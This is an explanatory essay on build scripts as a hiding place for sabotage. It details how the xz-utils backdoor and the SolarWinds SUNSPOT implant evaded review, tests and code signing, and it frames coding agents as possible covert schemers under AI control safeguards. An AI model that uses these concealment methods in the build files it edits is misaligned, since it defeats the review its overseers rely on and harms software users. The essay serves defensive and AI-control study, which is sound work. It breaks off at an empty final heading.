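# Build scripts as a hiding place for covert sabotage

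## What is a build script, and why does it matter who edits one?

A build script is a file whose instructions run when someone configures, compiles, tests, packages or installs software. Programmers write source code, and a build turns it into an artifact that a computer can run, such as a program, a library or an installer. Build scripts determine which files go into the artifact, which compiler options apply and what else happens during the build. In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) put the Linux kernel's build system at over 200,000 lines and point out that an attacker can exploit a C program through build files without modifying any of its C code.

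That makes build scripts a possible place for sabotage, meaning a deliberate change that harms the software's users or owners while looking like ordinary work. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands for a programmer, now do some of the editing. An organisation that uses them has reason to ask what a hostile edit could achieve and where it would be visible. Both depend on how source code becomes an installed program.

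### From repository to installed package

Suppose a few volunteers maintain a small C library that reads an image format. They keep it in a repository, a shared store that records the history of every file. Somebody who wants to change the library opens a pull request, a proposed change that another maintainer reviews before merging. The repository holds the C files, the tests, and build scripts, and different build scripts control each of the steps that follow.

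The first step is configuration. Unix systems differ in their compilers and in where they keep other libraries, and the image library has to adapt to each. Its maintainers therefore write a file named configure.ac, made up largely of macros, which are short named instructions that a tool expands into longer code. The macro language is m4 and the tool is Autoconf, from the GNU free-software project. GNU's *Making configure Scripts* shows in a diagram how Autoconf reads configure.ac, its own installed macro files and any that the project supplies, and produces a shell script named configure. A companion tool, Automake, turns a short file named Makefile.am into a template, Makefile.in. When a user runs configure, the script inspects the machine and fills in the template to produce the Makefile that controls compilation.

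One program therefore writes a second program, which writes the build instructions. Maintainers work on the top layer (GNU's *Basic Installation* advises them to edit configure.ac, not configure), while the machine executes the lower layers, which in a real project can run to thousands of lines of generated shell. All of this code runs with the privileges of whoever started the build, such as a developer's own account on a laptop or a service account on a build server. Neither is normally the administrator's account, but a developer's account can read that developer's files, which often include passwords and keys.

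To compile the project, the make program reads the Makefile and runs its commands under the same account. These commands compile each source file and link the results into a library. Projects that use CMake, an alternative to the GNU tools, describe both configuration and compilation in CMakeLists.txt. Pappas and Gazzillo observe that developers expect this step to touch only source code and produce a binary. This is only a convention, because a command in a Makefile is an ordinary shell command that can do whatever the account has permission to do.

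Typing "make check" then runs the library's tests, generally against the binary that make has just built. An image library needs sample images, some of them deliberately broken, and the project stores these test fixtures (data files that the tests read) beside the code. Many projects leave the testing to continuous integration (CI) servers, which build and test each proposed change automatically. A workflow file in the repository (.travis.yml for the Travis CI service) lists the commands. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to user, the operator of the build platform supplies the environment and isolates it from other builds, while the project decides which steps run inside. A single pull request can therefore change both the library and the commands that test it. Those commands run under the CI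 service's account, with any credentials that the project has given to the job, and Pappas and Gazzillo mention attacks that steal developers' credentials in this phase.

Packaging happens twice. The library's maintainers first make a release tarball, the archive of source files they publish for a version. Automake generates a rule for this, "make dist", which finds most of the files automatically. Maintainers list the rest in a variable named EXTRA_DIST. GNU's *Basics of Distribution* recommends against naming a whole directory there, because the rule then copies everything in it, including temporary editor files and the leftovers of earlier builds. The tarball also contains files that the repository usually lacks, such as the configure script. This script is the same on every system, so a developer generates it once and ships it, and ordinary users don't need the developer tools. Whoever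 makes the release runs "make dist" under their own account or lets CI run it.

A Linux distribution such as Debian then turns the tarball into a binary package for its users. The file debian/rules, an executable Makefile, controls this process. According to the manual page *deb-src-rules(5)*, the parts of the file that build the software must not require root privileges, which allow changes to anything on the machine, but the parts that clean up the source tree and assemble the binary packages run with them. This root access can be faked rather than real. The specification *rootless builds*, written for Debian's packaging tools, covers both kinds and adds a field for declaring that a package can be assembled without either.

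A maintainer or an automated release workflow then signs the package with a private key, so that users can check that it came from the key's holder and hasn't been altered since. Signing requires access to that key. A valid signature is no evidence of how the contents were produced, so a library sabotaged before signing still passes the check. SLSA therefore adds a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source and build system produced an artifact. At Build Level 3, currently the highest, the key that signs this record must be inaccessible from the environment where the project's own build steps run, because a harmful build script could otherwise sign a false record of the build.

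Installing software often requires higher privileges than compiling it. Users who build from the tarball run "make install", and GNU recommends that they configure and compile as a regular user and use root only for this command, if the destination belongs to root. For users who install the Debian package instead, Debian's *Package maintainer scripts and installation procedure* describes scripts named preinst and postinst, which the package manager runs before and after it unpacks the files. These scripts run with the same privileges as the installation, which for a system package normally means root. A packager's commands therefore run with full rights on the machines of people who will probably never read them.

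### The equivalents in other languages

Other languages have fewer layers, but several of them also run a package's own code while building or installing it.

In JavaScript projects, a package.json file can contain install hooks, which are scripts that the package manager npm runs when it installs the package. For years npm ran these hooks automatically for every dependency, meaning every outside package a project relies on. It also started a build for packages that declared no hook but contained a binding.gyp file. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced the end of both defaults, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed in July that version 12 runs such code only where a project has explicitly allowed it. The list of allowed packages is stored in the project's package.json, so anyone who can edit that file can also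 grant the permission.

In Python, setup.py can run code when a user installs a package from a source archive. But Robert, who compares package ecosystems on his blog, thinks that wheels, a prebuilt format, have neutralised the problem in practice. In Rust, the build tool Cargo looks for a file named build.rs, then compiles and runs it before compiling anything else in the package, according to Rust's *Build Scripts*.

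### Three places where a harmful change can sit

A harmful change to the image library can be in the reviewed repository, in the release tarball but not the repository, or on the build machine. A check that works in one of these places may be useless in another.

In the repository, anyone with access can read the change later, along with its author, its date and perhaps its reviewer. The change might be a new line in configure.ac, an altered CI workflow, or a test fixture that contains more than a test needs. SLSA's example of a harmful commit comes from SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a contractor with repository access pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor. According to SLSA, a second reviewer could have caught it. That seems right for a change whose effect is clear from the code, but it is much less certain for a subtle edit to a build file.

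Reviewers of pull requests never see a change that exists only in the release tarball. Comparing the tarball with the repository may not expose it either, because the two normally differ. Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, notes that projects usually add configure and its supporting macro files to the tarball but leave them out of the repository, so an extra macro file in the tarball doesn't look suspicious. The attackers behind the 2024 xz-utils backdoor combined two hiding places, putting the macro that started the attack only in the tarball and the harmful code itself among the test fixtures in the repository.

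SLSA uses the word "source" only for what people directly wrote or reviewed. It classes an archive of source code as a package, because somebody built the archive from something else. By that definition, a distribution that starts from a release tarball relies on an earlier build that it did not run and may have no record of. The same gap between source and package exists in package registries, the services from which tools such as npm download. SLSA cites event-stream, where the attacker controlled an innocuous dependency and published a malicious version of it with no corresponding change to its source code.

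An attacker who changes the build machine can alter the artifact during the build while the repository and the tarball both stay clean. In the SolarWinds case, an implant on the company's build platform added harmful behaviour during each build. An attacker can also use the build's settings, without breaking into the machine. SLSA describes an adversary who runs a project's official build process on the official source, but with a compiler flag that changes what the finished program does. Reading the source will not reveal either kind of change, so a defender has to examine the artifact or a trustworthy record of how the build ran.

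### Coding agents, scheming and control

A coding agent is a language model with access to tools. Someone gives it a task in ordinary words, such as making the image library compile on a new operating system. The agent reads and edits files, runs the build, reads the error messages and tries again until it has a pull request to submit. Repairing a build often means editing build scripts, so it is normal for an agent to change configure.ac or a CI workflow.

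How far those changes can reach depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only open pull requests can propose changes to the repository, but a reviewer checks them before they are merged. An agent that also prepares releases can affect the tarball, and one with command-line access to the build server can affect the build machine. The organisation makes these decisions, sometimes without noticing, when it sets up the agent's access.

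Scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of aims that its operators would reject, while it appears to cooperate. A scheming agent might sabotage the library by breaking it on purpose. Another agent could make an identical edit by mistake, which would not be sabotage, and a reviewer who sees only the edit may be unable to tell which it is. An AI control setting is a deployment whose safeguards are meant to hold even if the AI doing the work is scheming. Its designers cannot accept the agent's explanation of a change, or its record of good work, as proof that the change is safe, because a scheming agent would take care to supply both.

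An organisation can make this assumption as a precaution even if it thinks present agents are very unlikely to scheme. Software security already has similar rules. SLSA's remedy for the abuse of robot accounts is to have two people review every change, including those a robot wrote, and nobody takes this as an accusation against the staff who must also follow the rule. But SLSA is concerned with an outsider who takes control of the robot, which involves a break-in that someone might detect. In a control setting, the robot itself may be the adversary, and it has legitimate access.

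Human attackers have already used build scripts and build machines against the users of widely installed software, and investigators have since analysed some of those attacks step by step. What can an organisation learn from these attacks if it cannot trust the agent that edits its build scripts?

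## How did the xz-utils backdoor hide in macros and test files?

xz-utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems carry. It comes with a library, liblzma, which other programs use to read and write compressed files. Lasse Collin had long maintained it as an unpaid hobby when, in February and March 2024, his co-maintainer published two releases with a backdoor, meaning hidden code that lets an outsider into a system. The co-maintainer used the name Jia Tan. No C file in the repository contained the backdoor. Build scripts assembled it on the machines where Linux distributions compiled the library.

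### How the attacker came to make the releases

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch, a harmless one, to 29 October 2021. Jia Tan sent more patches, and Collin merged several. Between April and June 2022, two other correspondents, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over maintenance. He replied on 8 June that long-term mental health issues, among other things, limited what he could do. Three weeks later he described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, many people now believe that the attackers invented these correspondents to pressure Collin.

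By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes without asking. Cox says Jia Tan built releases starting with version 5.4.2, in March 2023. Collin's later audit of the project, published on its website, Tukaani, corrects this slightly. Jia Tan signed the 5.4.2 tag in the repository, but Collin made that tarball, and Jia Tan's own tarballs in the series begin with 5.4.3. The difference matters because the attack depended on control of the tarball, not just commit access.

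In June 2023 a contributor named Hans Jansen sent patches that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a checksum function whenever a program starts. Cox found no other trace of Jansen on the internet before 2024. The patches used a GNU feature called the indirect function, or ifunc, in which a small piece of code (the resolver) runs while a program loads and returns the address of the version to use. This is a normal optimisation, and Collin reworked the final commit himself. But the backdoor needed to run as early as a resolver does, while the program's table of function addresses can still be changed.

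Jia Tan also made two changes affecting OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs unusual inputs to make them crash. In March 2023 Jia Tan redirected its bug reports for xz, and in July disabled ifunc in its test builds, saying that ifunc was incompatible with a tool for detecting memory errors. Cox allows that this may have been innocent. Bachmeyer (2024), in *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor*, points out that if the incompatibility was an excuse, it was a clever one, because the backdoor stays out of builds without ifunc.

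The attack itself took about six weeks. The dates below come from Cox, Bachmeyer and the project's commits.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Jia Tan adds build-to-host.m4 to .gitignore, the list of files that the repository leaves out |
| 23 February | Jia Tan adds five test fixtures, including the two that hold the hidden code |
| 24 February | Jia Tan publishes release 5.6.0, with an altered build-to-host.m4 in the tarball |
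| 26 February | Debian's unstable branch takes 5.6.0; Jia Tan writes the change to the Landlock test |
| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions start to show memory errors in liblzma |
| 8–9 March | Jia Tan revises the two fixtures and publishes release 5.6.1 |
| 25–27 March | "Hans Jansen" asks Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and Debian does |
| 28 March | Andres Freund privately alerts Debian and other distributions |
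| 29 March | Freund publishes his findings |

Bachmeyer dates the revised fixtures to 8 March and Cox to 9 March. Both are probably right, because the date depends on the time zone. A log in *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests*, by the GitHub user oogali, shows another commit from the same batch stamped 10:05 on 9 March in a time zone eight hours ahead of UTC. It was still the evening of 8 March in the United States at that time.

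In the first step in the table, Jia Tan told the repository to ignore build-to-host.m4, the file that later started the attack. According to Collin's audit, this edit was correct. The project's set-up script generates build-to-host.m4 along with several other macro files, and the repository was supposed to ignore them all, so a careful reviewer would have approved the edit.

### What the release did when someone built it

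In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a message to the oss-security mailing list, Freund (2024) reported that one part of the backdoor was only in the tarballs. That part was a changed copy of build-to-host.m4, a macro file from Gnulib, GNU's collection of shared source code. Funk (2024), replying in the same thread, compared it with the genuine file and found a few added passages and a serial number of 30 instead of 3. Bachmeyer found that no committed version of configure.ac had ever called the file's macro, but that GNU's translation tool, gettext, had begun to depend on it in February 2023, so anyone who prepared a release with a recent gettext would expect to see the file in the tarball.

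When someone configured the package, the lines added to the macro searched the source tree for a file containing a particular marker. They found a test fixture whose name described it as a corrupt .xz file. According to the project's notes on its fixtures, the file had three segments and the middle one was damaged. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* shows that the damage consisted of swapped byte values. The macro swapped them back, decompressed the result with the xz program already on the machine, and passed it to the shell to run.

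The extracted script was short. It opened a second, larger test file, labelled as good, picked out certain stretches of it, undid a simple cipher and ran the result, a much longer script. Nobody could have read either script in the repository without first knowing how to unpack it.

The longer script ran twice. On its first run, at the end of configuration, it edited the Makefile that configure had just generated for liblzma. The new lines imitated Automake's variable names, and the script scattered them through the file so that a reader would not see them together. One line looked like an ordinary linker option but started the unpacking again. Others changed the compiler and linker settings, notably to make every resolver run as soon as a program started.

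Then make ran the edited Makefile, which ran the script a second time. This time the script extracted an object file from the larger fixture. An object file is compiled code that a linker can join to a library. The script passed altered copies of two of the library's source files straight to the compiler, without changing the originals on disk, and joined the hidden object file to one of the results. It then deleted its temporary files, and make linked the library as usual. Because make compiles both source files normally before the script replaces the results, Bachmeyer withdrew his earlier suggestion that an extremely observant user might notice make skipping them.

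The finished library was an ordinary liblzma with added code that targeted sshd, the OpenSSH server program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH itself doesn't use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions modify sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts a system's services, and the library they use for this depends on liblzma. On those systems, the backdoored resolver ran inside sshd at start-up and arranged to replace the address of a function that checks cryptographic keys. From then on, Cox explains, an attacker who sent the right hidden message at the beginning of a connection could run any command without logging in. Distributions that didn't modify sshd this way, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, were not exposed to this attack.

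### The conditions for activation

The longer script stopped silently unless a series of conditions listed by Freund and Cox held. The machine had to be an x86-64 Linux system using the GNU compiler and linker, ifunc had to be available, and the build had to be producing a shared library. The script also modified the Makefile only if it found signs that the build was for a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format used by Fedora and Red Hat).

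Some of these conditions were technically necessary. For example, the hidden object file was x86-64 code and could not have run on other architectures. The packaging condition is different, and Freund thought its likely purpose was to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A developer who built from the repository would not have had the altered macro, and one who compiled the tarball by hand would have had it but still obtained a clean library. Only a distribution's packaging process, which usually runs unattended on a server, produced the backdoored library.

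If compilation failed partway through, the script restored the original files. This was presumably also for concealment, because someone would likely read the log if the build broke.

The backdoor had a second set of conditions at run time. Freund observed that the program's path had to be /usr/sbin/sshd, a variable describing the user's terminal had to be unset, and certain debugging settings had to be off. When he first started sshd outside systemd, the slowdown he was trying to explain did not appear. People generally start programs by hand from a terminal, which sets the terminal variable, so starting sshd this way to investigate a problem would keep the backdoor inactive.

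Rebuilding the package elsewhere would not have helped either. GNU Guix, a distribution that emphasizes reproducible builds, has a command for comparing its published packages with a user's own rebuild. Bachmeyer argues that the two would have matched, because both start from the same tarball and the backdoor would be in both or in neither. A reproducible build shows only that an artifact follows from its source, and here the backdoor was already in the tarball that everyone treated as the source.

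### The full stop that switched off a sandbox

Jia Tan also made a smaller change that, unlike the backdoor's trigger, went through the repository as readable text. That makes it the closer precedent for an organisation whose coding agent submits edits to build files.

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files it doesn't need. The xz command uses it as a sandbox, to limit the harm a malicious compressed file can do by exploiting a bug in xz. Older systems lack Landlock, so the build runs a feature test. It tries to compile a very small C program that refers to Landlock, and includes the sandbox if the compilation succeeds.

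Velvindron (2024) posted the details of the change to the oss-security thread. Jia Tan wrote it on 26 February 2024 as a fix to the Landlock feature test, explaining in the commit message that the old test looked only for a header file, which a system can have without the system calls that Landlock requires. That reason was sensible, and the new test did check for more. But in CMakeLists.txt, the CMake build script, the test's small C program included a line containing only a full stop. sjw (2024), another participant in the thread, reproduced the edit. The line is not valid C, so the program could never compile on any system. CMake would therefore always treat Landlock as unavailable and build xz without the sandbox, unless the person building had explicitly demanded the sandbox, in which case it would report an error.

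Collin removed the full stop on 30 March, the day after Freund's report. His commit, *CMake: Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check* (2024), changes a single line, with the comment "It never enabled it." He kept the rest of Jia Tan's new test. His audit also describes the full stop as sabotage of the Landlock detection.

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* puts the typo in the configure script and dates it 28 February. But the edit that sjw and Collin show is in CMakeLists.txt, and sjw could not reproduce the fault in the Autotools build. The dates probably differ by two days because Git records when an author wrote a change separately from when someone committed it.

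Cox notes that the commit with the sabotaged line lists Collin as committer, and he considers two explanations, that Collin missed the typo or that Jia Tan forged his name. He thinks the first is more likely because Jia Tan hadn't bothered with forgery elsewhere. Collin's audit supports this view, since he reports no signs of committer fraud anywhere in the history. It seems, then, that an experienced maintainer who knew this build system better than anybody committed the sabotaged line himself. He may not have read it closely, since he had worked with Jia Tan for two years by then and could have committed the patch after a glance.

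The edit probably did little practical damage. Only 5.6.1 of the two backdoored releases contained it, and sjw knew of no distribution that built xz with CMake. Its purpose is unclear. Cox observes that the sandbox is part of the xz command, not liblzma, so disabling it did not help the attack on sshd. He suspects it was preparation for something else.

The edit was still very well suited to its place, because people expect feature tests to fail on some machines and take a failure as information about the machine. In a Fedora build log in Red Hat Bugzilla's *Consider building with --disable-sandbox*, the working Autotools test leaves a line reporting that Landlock is usable, among other lines of the same kind. The sabotaged test would have left at most a "no" in a similar list. xz also compressed and decompressed exactly as before, so no test of its ordinary functions would have failed.

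It is also hard to tell from the edit alone whether it was deliberate, because people often leave stray characters in files. If the same commit had come from a contributor not linked to a backdoor, most readers would have taken the full stop for a mistake, and they might well have been right. The public comments that sjw credits with spotting it came only after Freund's report, which gave people a reason to reread everything Jia Tan had touched. The full stop had been public for about a month by then.

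### How the backdoor came to light

Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, noticed that logins on computers running Debian's unstable branch were using a surprising amount of processor time. He also saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for misuse of memory. In his report, a login attempt under a nonexistent user name took about 0.3 seconds with the normal library and about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored one. He traced the delay to liblzma, where the backdoor was slowly working through tables of function names in memory. At first he thought the fault was in Debian's package, but he later found that it came from the xz project itself.

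The Valgrind errors had reached other people several weeks earlier. Red Hat's distributions began to show them on 4 March. On 8 March Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix to the C code, which Cox calls a misdirection, and then replaced the two test files, where the real fault was. The stated reason was that the old files contained random data from Jia Tan's machine and that a fixed seed would make the new ones reproducible. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor* quotes a Fedora packager who had helped Jia Tan "to fix the valgrind issue" and learned afterwards that the backdoor had caused it. The new ifunc code also had a genuine bug, which made xz crash on Gentoo from the day 5.6.0 was released, and Jia Tan fixed that too. Packagers who saw trouble in this part of the library could therefore attribute it to a real bug that a helpful maintainer was visibly working on.

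In version 5.6.1, the hidden script also searched the test files for other marked passages to unpack and run, though none existed yet. Cox interprets this as an update mechanism that would let the attackers change the backdoor by adding a new test file, without needing another excuse to rewrite old ones.

According to Collin's audit, the project's tests did use the two fixtures. The test script picks up every file in the directory that matches a naming pattern, so adding a fixture is enough to have it tested. On Collin's account, the suite had been decompressing these files all along and confirming that they behaved as their names indicated. Freund, by contrast, wrote that version 5.6.0 didn't use them in any test, which would have been a clue for an attentive reviewer. The tests offered limited protection because they check only whether xz handles a file correctly, not what else the file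 might contain. Reviewers also couldn't have compared the fixtures with a readable original. According to a note that predated Jia Tan, people had made many of these files by hand in a byte editor, and there was no better source code for them than the files themselves.

When Jia Tan prepared version 5.4.5, Collin saw that the tarball recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. The natural explanation was that Jia Tan had typed the wrong command, but Jia Tan would not admit it, so Collin kept asking. He made his own tarball, compared the two, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. Jia Tan's 5.4.5 tarball was clean, but the same comparison on 5.6.0 would very likely have exposed the altered macro.

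Luck and unrelated work also limited the damage. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma at start-up, and the systemd project merged the change on 5 March. Cox says this appears to defeat the attack. Some observers think the attackers hurried because they expected this change, but 5.6.0 was already out when the proposal appeared, and only two passing mentions in late January could have warned them. The backdoored versions reached Debian's unstable and testing branches and pre-release versions of Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

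### The clean-up and the audit

Debian returned to an older version of xz on 28 March, and two days later it halted its builds to rebuild the build machines from its stable branch. Cox guesses that Debian did this because the malicious xz might have escaped the build sandbox. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin's statement *xz backdoor* (2024) explains that he published clean releases on 29 May and left the malicious test files in the repository's history, where they are harmless without the trigger. Removing them would have meant dropping eight commits.

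Those eight are a small share of more than two years of contributions. Collin, the maintainer, reviewed Jia Tan's commits and found that the great majority were sound, though some had the usual small mistakes. The tarballs from before 5.6.0 were clean. His notes date the first preparatory commit to January 2024. He also recalls mentioning a setting called the dictionary size that month, which provided "a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code". His recollection fits a 23 January commit in oogali's log that reduces the dictionary size in two test files, so his advice may have provided cover for that malicious edit.

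The audit cleared several changes that others had suspected. Bachmeyer had flagged a February commit as very suspicious because it prepared for the removal of some bounds checks, which guard against reading past the end of a block of memory. Collin replies that he had asked for the change and edited it himself, and that both mathematics and experiment had confirmed it was safe. LWN mentions that Jia Tan rewrote the project's security policy to try to contain disclosure of vulnerabilities. Collin had thought it reasonable to simplify that file, although he would have preferred a secrecy period shorter than the 90 days Jia Tan wanted to keep. Even though these readers knew the author was an attacker, they had difficulty telling the harmful commits from the harmless ones.

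Copies of the backdoor remained available after the repair. In August 2025, *Persistent Risk* (2025), a report by the software analysis firm Binarly, identified 12 Debian images on Docker Hub that still contained it. An image is a ready-made file system from which users start containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. People often build new images on top of old ones, so Binarly also searched for images built on these 12 and counted more than 35 affected images in total. Judging by their names, two of them are for running automated builds. The true number could be much higher, because Binarly examined only a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories, covered only Debian, and did not look for images built on the descendants it found. Binarly asked for the Debian images to be removed, but Debian's maintainers left them in place because they believed users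 should rely on current ones. Binarly partly agrees and concedes that the danger is limited, since an attacker would need the backdoor's private key and network access to a container that runs an SSH server.

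## How did the SolarWinds attackers change a product without changing its repository?

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In spring 2020 the company shipped Orion updates containing a backdoor, which investigators later named SUNBURST. The attackers had broken into the company's network, reached a server that built Orion, and installed a program that replaced one source file while a build was running. Most public knowledge of this program comes from *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate. The attackers never proposed a change to anyone, whereas Jia Tan had to win a maintainer's trust to get the xz backdoor into a release.

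Orion was a valuable target because administrators commonly give it far-reaching privileges so that it can monitor all their equipment, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Krebs on Security (2020) reported from a company filing that about 33,000 of SolarWinds' more than 300,000 customers used Orion.

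### From the break-in to the disclosure

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, written after five months of investigation, describes evidence that the attackers had access for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019. That puts their first access in January 2019 or earlier. Press reports such as Krebs on Security (2021) give 4 September 2019 instead. They took that date from SolarWinds, but the company's January 2021 post, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, described September 2019 only as the time of the earliest suspicious activity investigators had found so far.

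SolarWinds could not determine exactly when or how the attackers got in. It listed three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another firm's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, later sued SolarWinds for misleading investors. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the attackers used stolen credentials to join the company's private network from a device that SolarWinds did not manage, a weakness that one of its engineers had pointed out in 2018. These remain allegations, because the SEC dropped the case in November 2025 (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025).

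On either account, the attackers spent most of a year studying the company before they altered a build. They read staff email and had access to the development environment. They also moved files that SolarWinds believes held Orion's source code, though it could not determine their contents. CrowdStrike concluded that the attackers understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote SUNSPOT.

In autumn 2019 the attackers tested the method with harmless code. SolarWinds dates this to October, and the SEC to November. The altered release went out to customers and nobody noticed anything wrong, so the attackers knew they could get their own code into the product.

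SUNSPOT's build timestamp is 20 February 2020, the day SolarWinds says the SUNBURST insertions began. One backdoored file has a signature dated 24 March. In June the attackers removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems, but customers who had installed the updates still had it. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020 and acknowledged it publicly the next day. That same day FireEye, the security firm that had uncovered the campaign, published its analysis, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

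### How SUNSPOT exchanged the file

SolarWinds compiled Orion with MsBuild.exe, a Microsoft tool that reads a product's project files and runs the compiler on the source files they list. A build server may run this tool many times a day and for several products, so SUNSPOT had to recognise an Orion build. It also had to replace its target source file before the compiler read it.

The attackers created a scheduled task that started SUNSPOT whenever the server booted. Its file name resembled that of a genuine Windows component. According to CrowdStrike, SUNSPOT first gave itself a debugging privilege, which lets one program read another's memory. Then it checked the list of running programs every second. When it found MsBuild.exe, it read the command that had started the tool from the tool's memory and searched that command for the location of the Orion project.

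If the location matched, SUNSPOT backed up a source file named InventoryManager.cs and replaced it with a version containing the original code plus SUNBURST. MsBuild compiled that version with the rest of the source code. When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup. A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen what SolarWinds' programmers had written.

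FireEye found that the attackers used the same technique on victims' networks, where they would replace a legitimate utility with their own, run it, and put the real one back. It advised defenders to search file-access logs for that quick sequence of deletions and creations. A similar log on the build server would presumably have shown a source file changing twice during a single build, which is odd because a compiler only needs to read its source files. But someone would have had to keep such a log and check it. According to SC Media's *Sunspot malware scoured servers for SolarWinds builds that it could weaponize*, companies tend to run build servers for their developers' convenience, with less of the deep monitoring that would catch malicious activity.

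### Why the builds did not fail

If SUNSPOT had broken a build, developers would have investigated and might have found the program. Much of its design deals with this risk.

Before replacing InventoryManager.cs, SUNSPOT computed the file's checksum, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and went ahead only if it matched the one the attackers expected. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited the file, the attackers' version might no longer have fitted the rest of Orion, and compilation could have failed. SUNSPOT would have left that build alone, so even an ordinary edit to the file would have stopped the attack until the attackers prepared a new version. SUNSPOT also stored its replacement file in encrypted form and used a second checksum to confirm that it had decrypted the file correctly.

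Compilers also print warnings about legal but questionable code, and an unfamiliar warning in the build log could have made someone curious. The attackers enclosed their additions in standard instructions that turn warnings off and then on again. They also built in a safe way to stop SUNSPOT. On a signal, it would finish any file swap in progress before quitting. Killing it halfway through a swap could have left Orion's source unable to compile. SUNSPOT also kept an encrypted log of its errors, including a code for failing to restore the original file.

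The attackers also took precautions in the finished product. The code that started SUNBURST ran in the background and discarded any error, so a fault there was unlikely to crash Orion and prompt a support call. The hidden script in xz-utils similarly restored the original files if compilation failed. In both cases the attackers had taken care to make the build succeed, so a successful build was no evidence that the result was safe.

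### Why the signature gave no protection

The altered source file became part of a library named SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll. SolarWinds signed this library with its own certificate, as it did with every release, and posted updates containing it on its own website, where administrators downloaded them.

A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because SolarWinds signed the library after the build had added the backdoor. The attackers did not need to steal the signing key, so better protection for the key would not have stopped them. To stop them, SolarWinds would have had to check before signing that the library matched the source in its repository.

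Testing the update before installing it widely would probably not have helped either. FireEye found that SUNBURST did nothing until the library had been on a machine for 12 to 14 days. It also stayed inactive if it detected certain security tools. After the wait, it contacted the attackers, disguising its messages as traffic from the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine SolarWinds feature. The attackers could then use it to copy files to the machine, run programs and switch off services.

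### How many organisations the attackers pursued

In December 2020 SolarWinds told the SEC that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. News reports often gave this as the number of organisations hacked, and SolarWinds objected. The figure came from its download records. Some customers who downloaded the update never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not reach the attackers.

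The attackers also selected their victims. SUNBURST's first messages included the encoded name of the network it was running on, and the reply determined whether SUNBURST went any further. From a sample of this traffic, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. Official figures are close to this estimate, though SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number. The SEC put the number of secondary attacks at approximately 100. White House adviser Anne Neuberger counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, as Fox reported in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (2021). Her count may include organisations the attackers entered by other means, since CISA found that they also guessed passwords and used poorly secured administrator accounts.

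The attackers used the backdoor against well under 1% of the customers who downloaded it. The rest were still exposed, and the attackers decided which customers to leave alone.

### No build script changed

The SolarWinds attackers attacked the build process without tampering with a build script, according to CrowdStrike's account. They changed the contents of InventoryManager.cs for the length of the build, and MsBuild compiled that file as the project files specified. Nor did a build script start SUNSPOT, since Windows launched it at boot.

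SolarWinds states that the attackers did not modify its repository. This is the company's own claim about its own systems, but SUNSPOT's design supports it. The attackers would have had little reason to replace the file and restore it at every build if the repository had already contained the backdoor. Some descriptions are less precise about what they changed. Krebs on Security wrote that the intruders injected the backdoor "into the Orion source code", which is true only of the temporary copy on the build server. CISA described them as adding a malicious version of the finished library, which could suggest that they inserted a ready-made file. That wording dates from the weeks before the SUNSPOT analysis appeared.

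The attackers could have replaced a build file at some stage, although neither CrowdStrike nor SolarWinds reports that they did. SUNSPOT could replace several files, but the copy that CrowdStrike analysed replaced only one. SolarWinds also refers to an "updated version" of the injection tool in February 2020. This implies an earlier version, presumably for the autumn trial, which CrowdStrike's analysis does not cover.

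Reviewing the repository could not have exposed the attack, because no commit or pull request contained the change. The US Justice Department found suspicious activity involving an Orion server before the attack was public, and its investigators named a specific file to SolarWinds. According to Wired's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, the company's engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code. If they were searching the source in the repository, they would not have found the attackers' change there.

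The backdoor was visible in the finished library. Ordinary tools can turn Orion's compiled code back into readable source, and CrowdStrike showed the attackers' source beside the recovered version; the two differed only slightly. Anyone who had compared source recovered from the shipped library with the repository would have found a large block of code that no SolarWinds programmer had written. The company has since begun to build its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and to compare the results, a remedy related to reproducible builds.

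### What each case can be cited for

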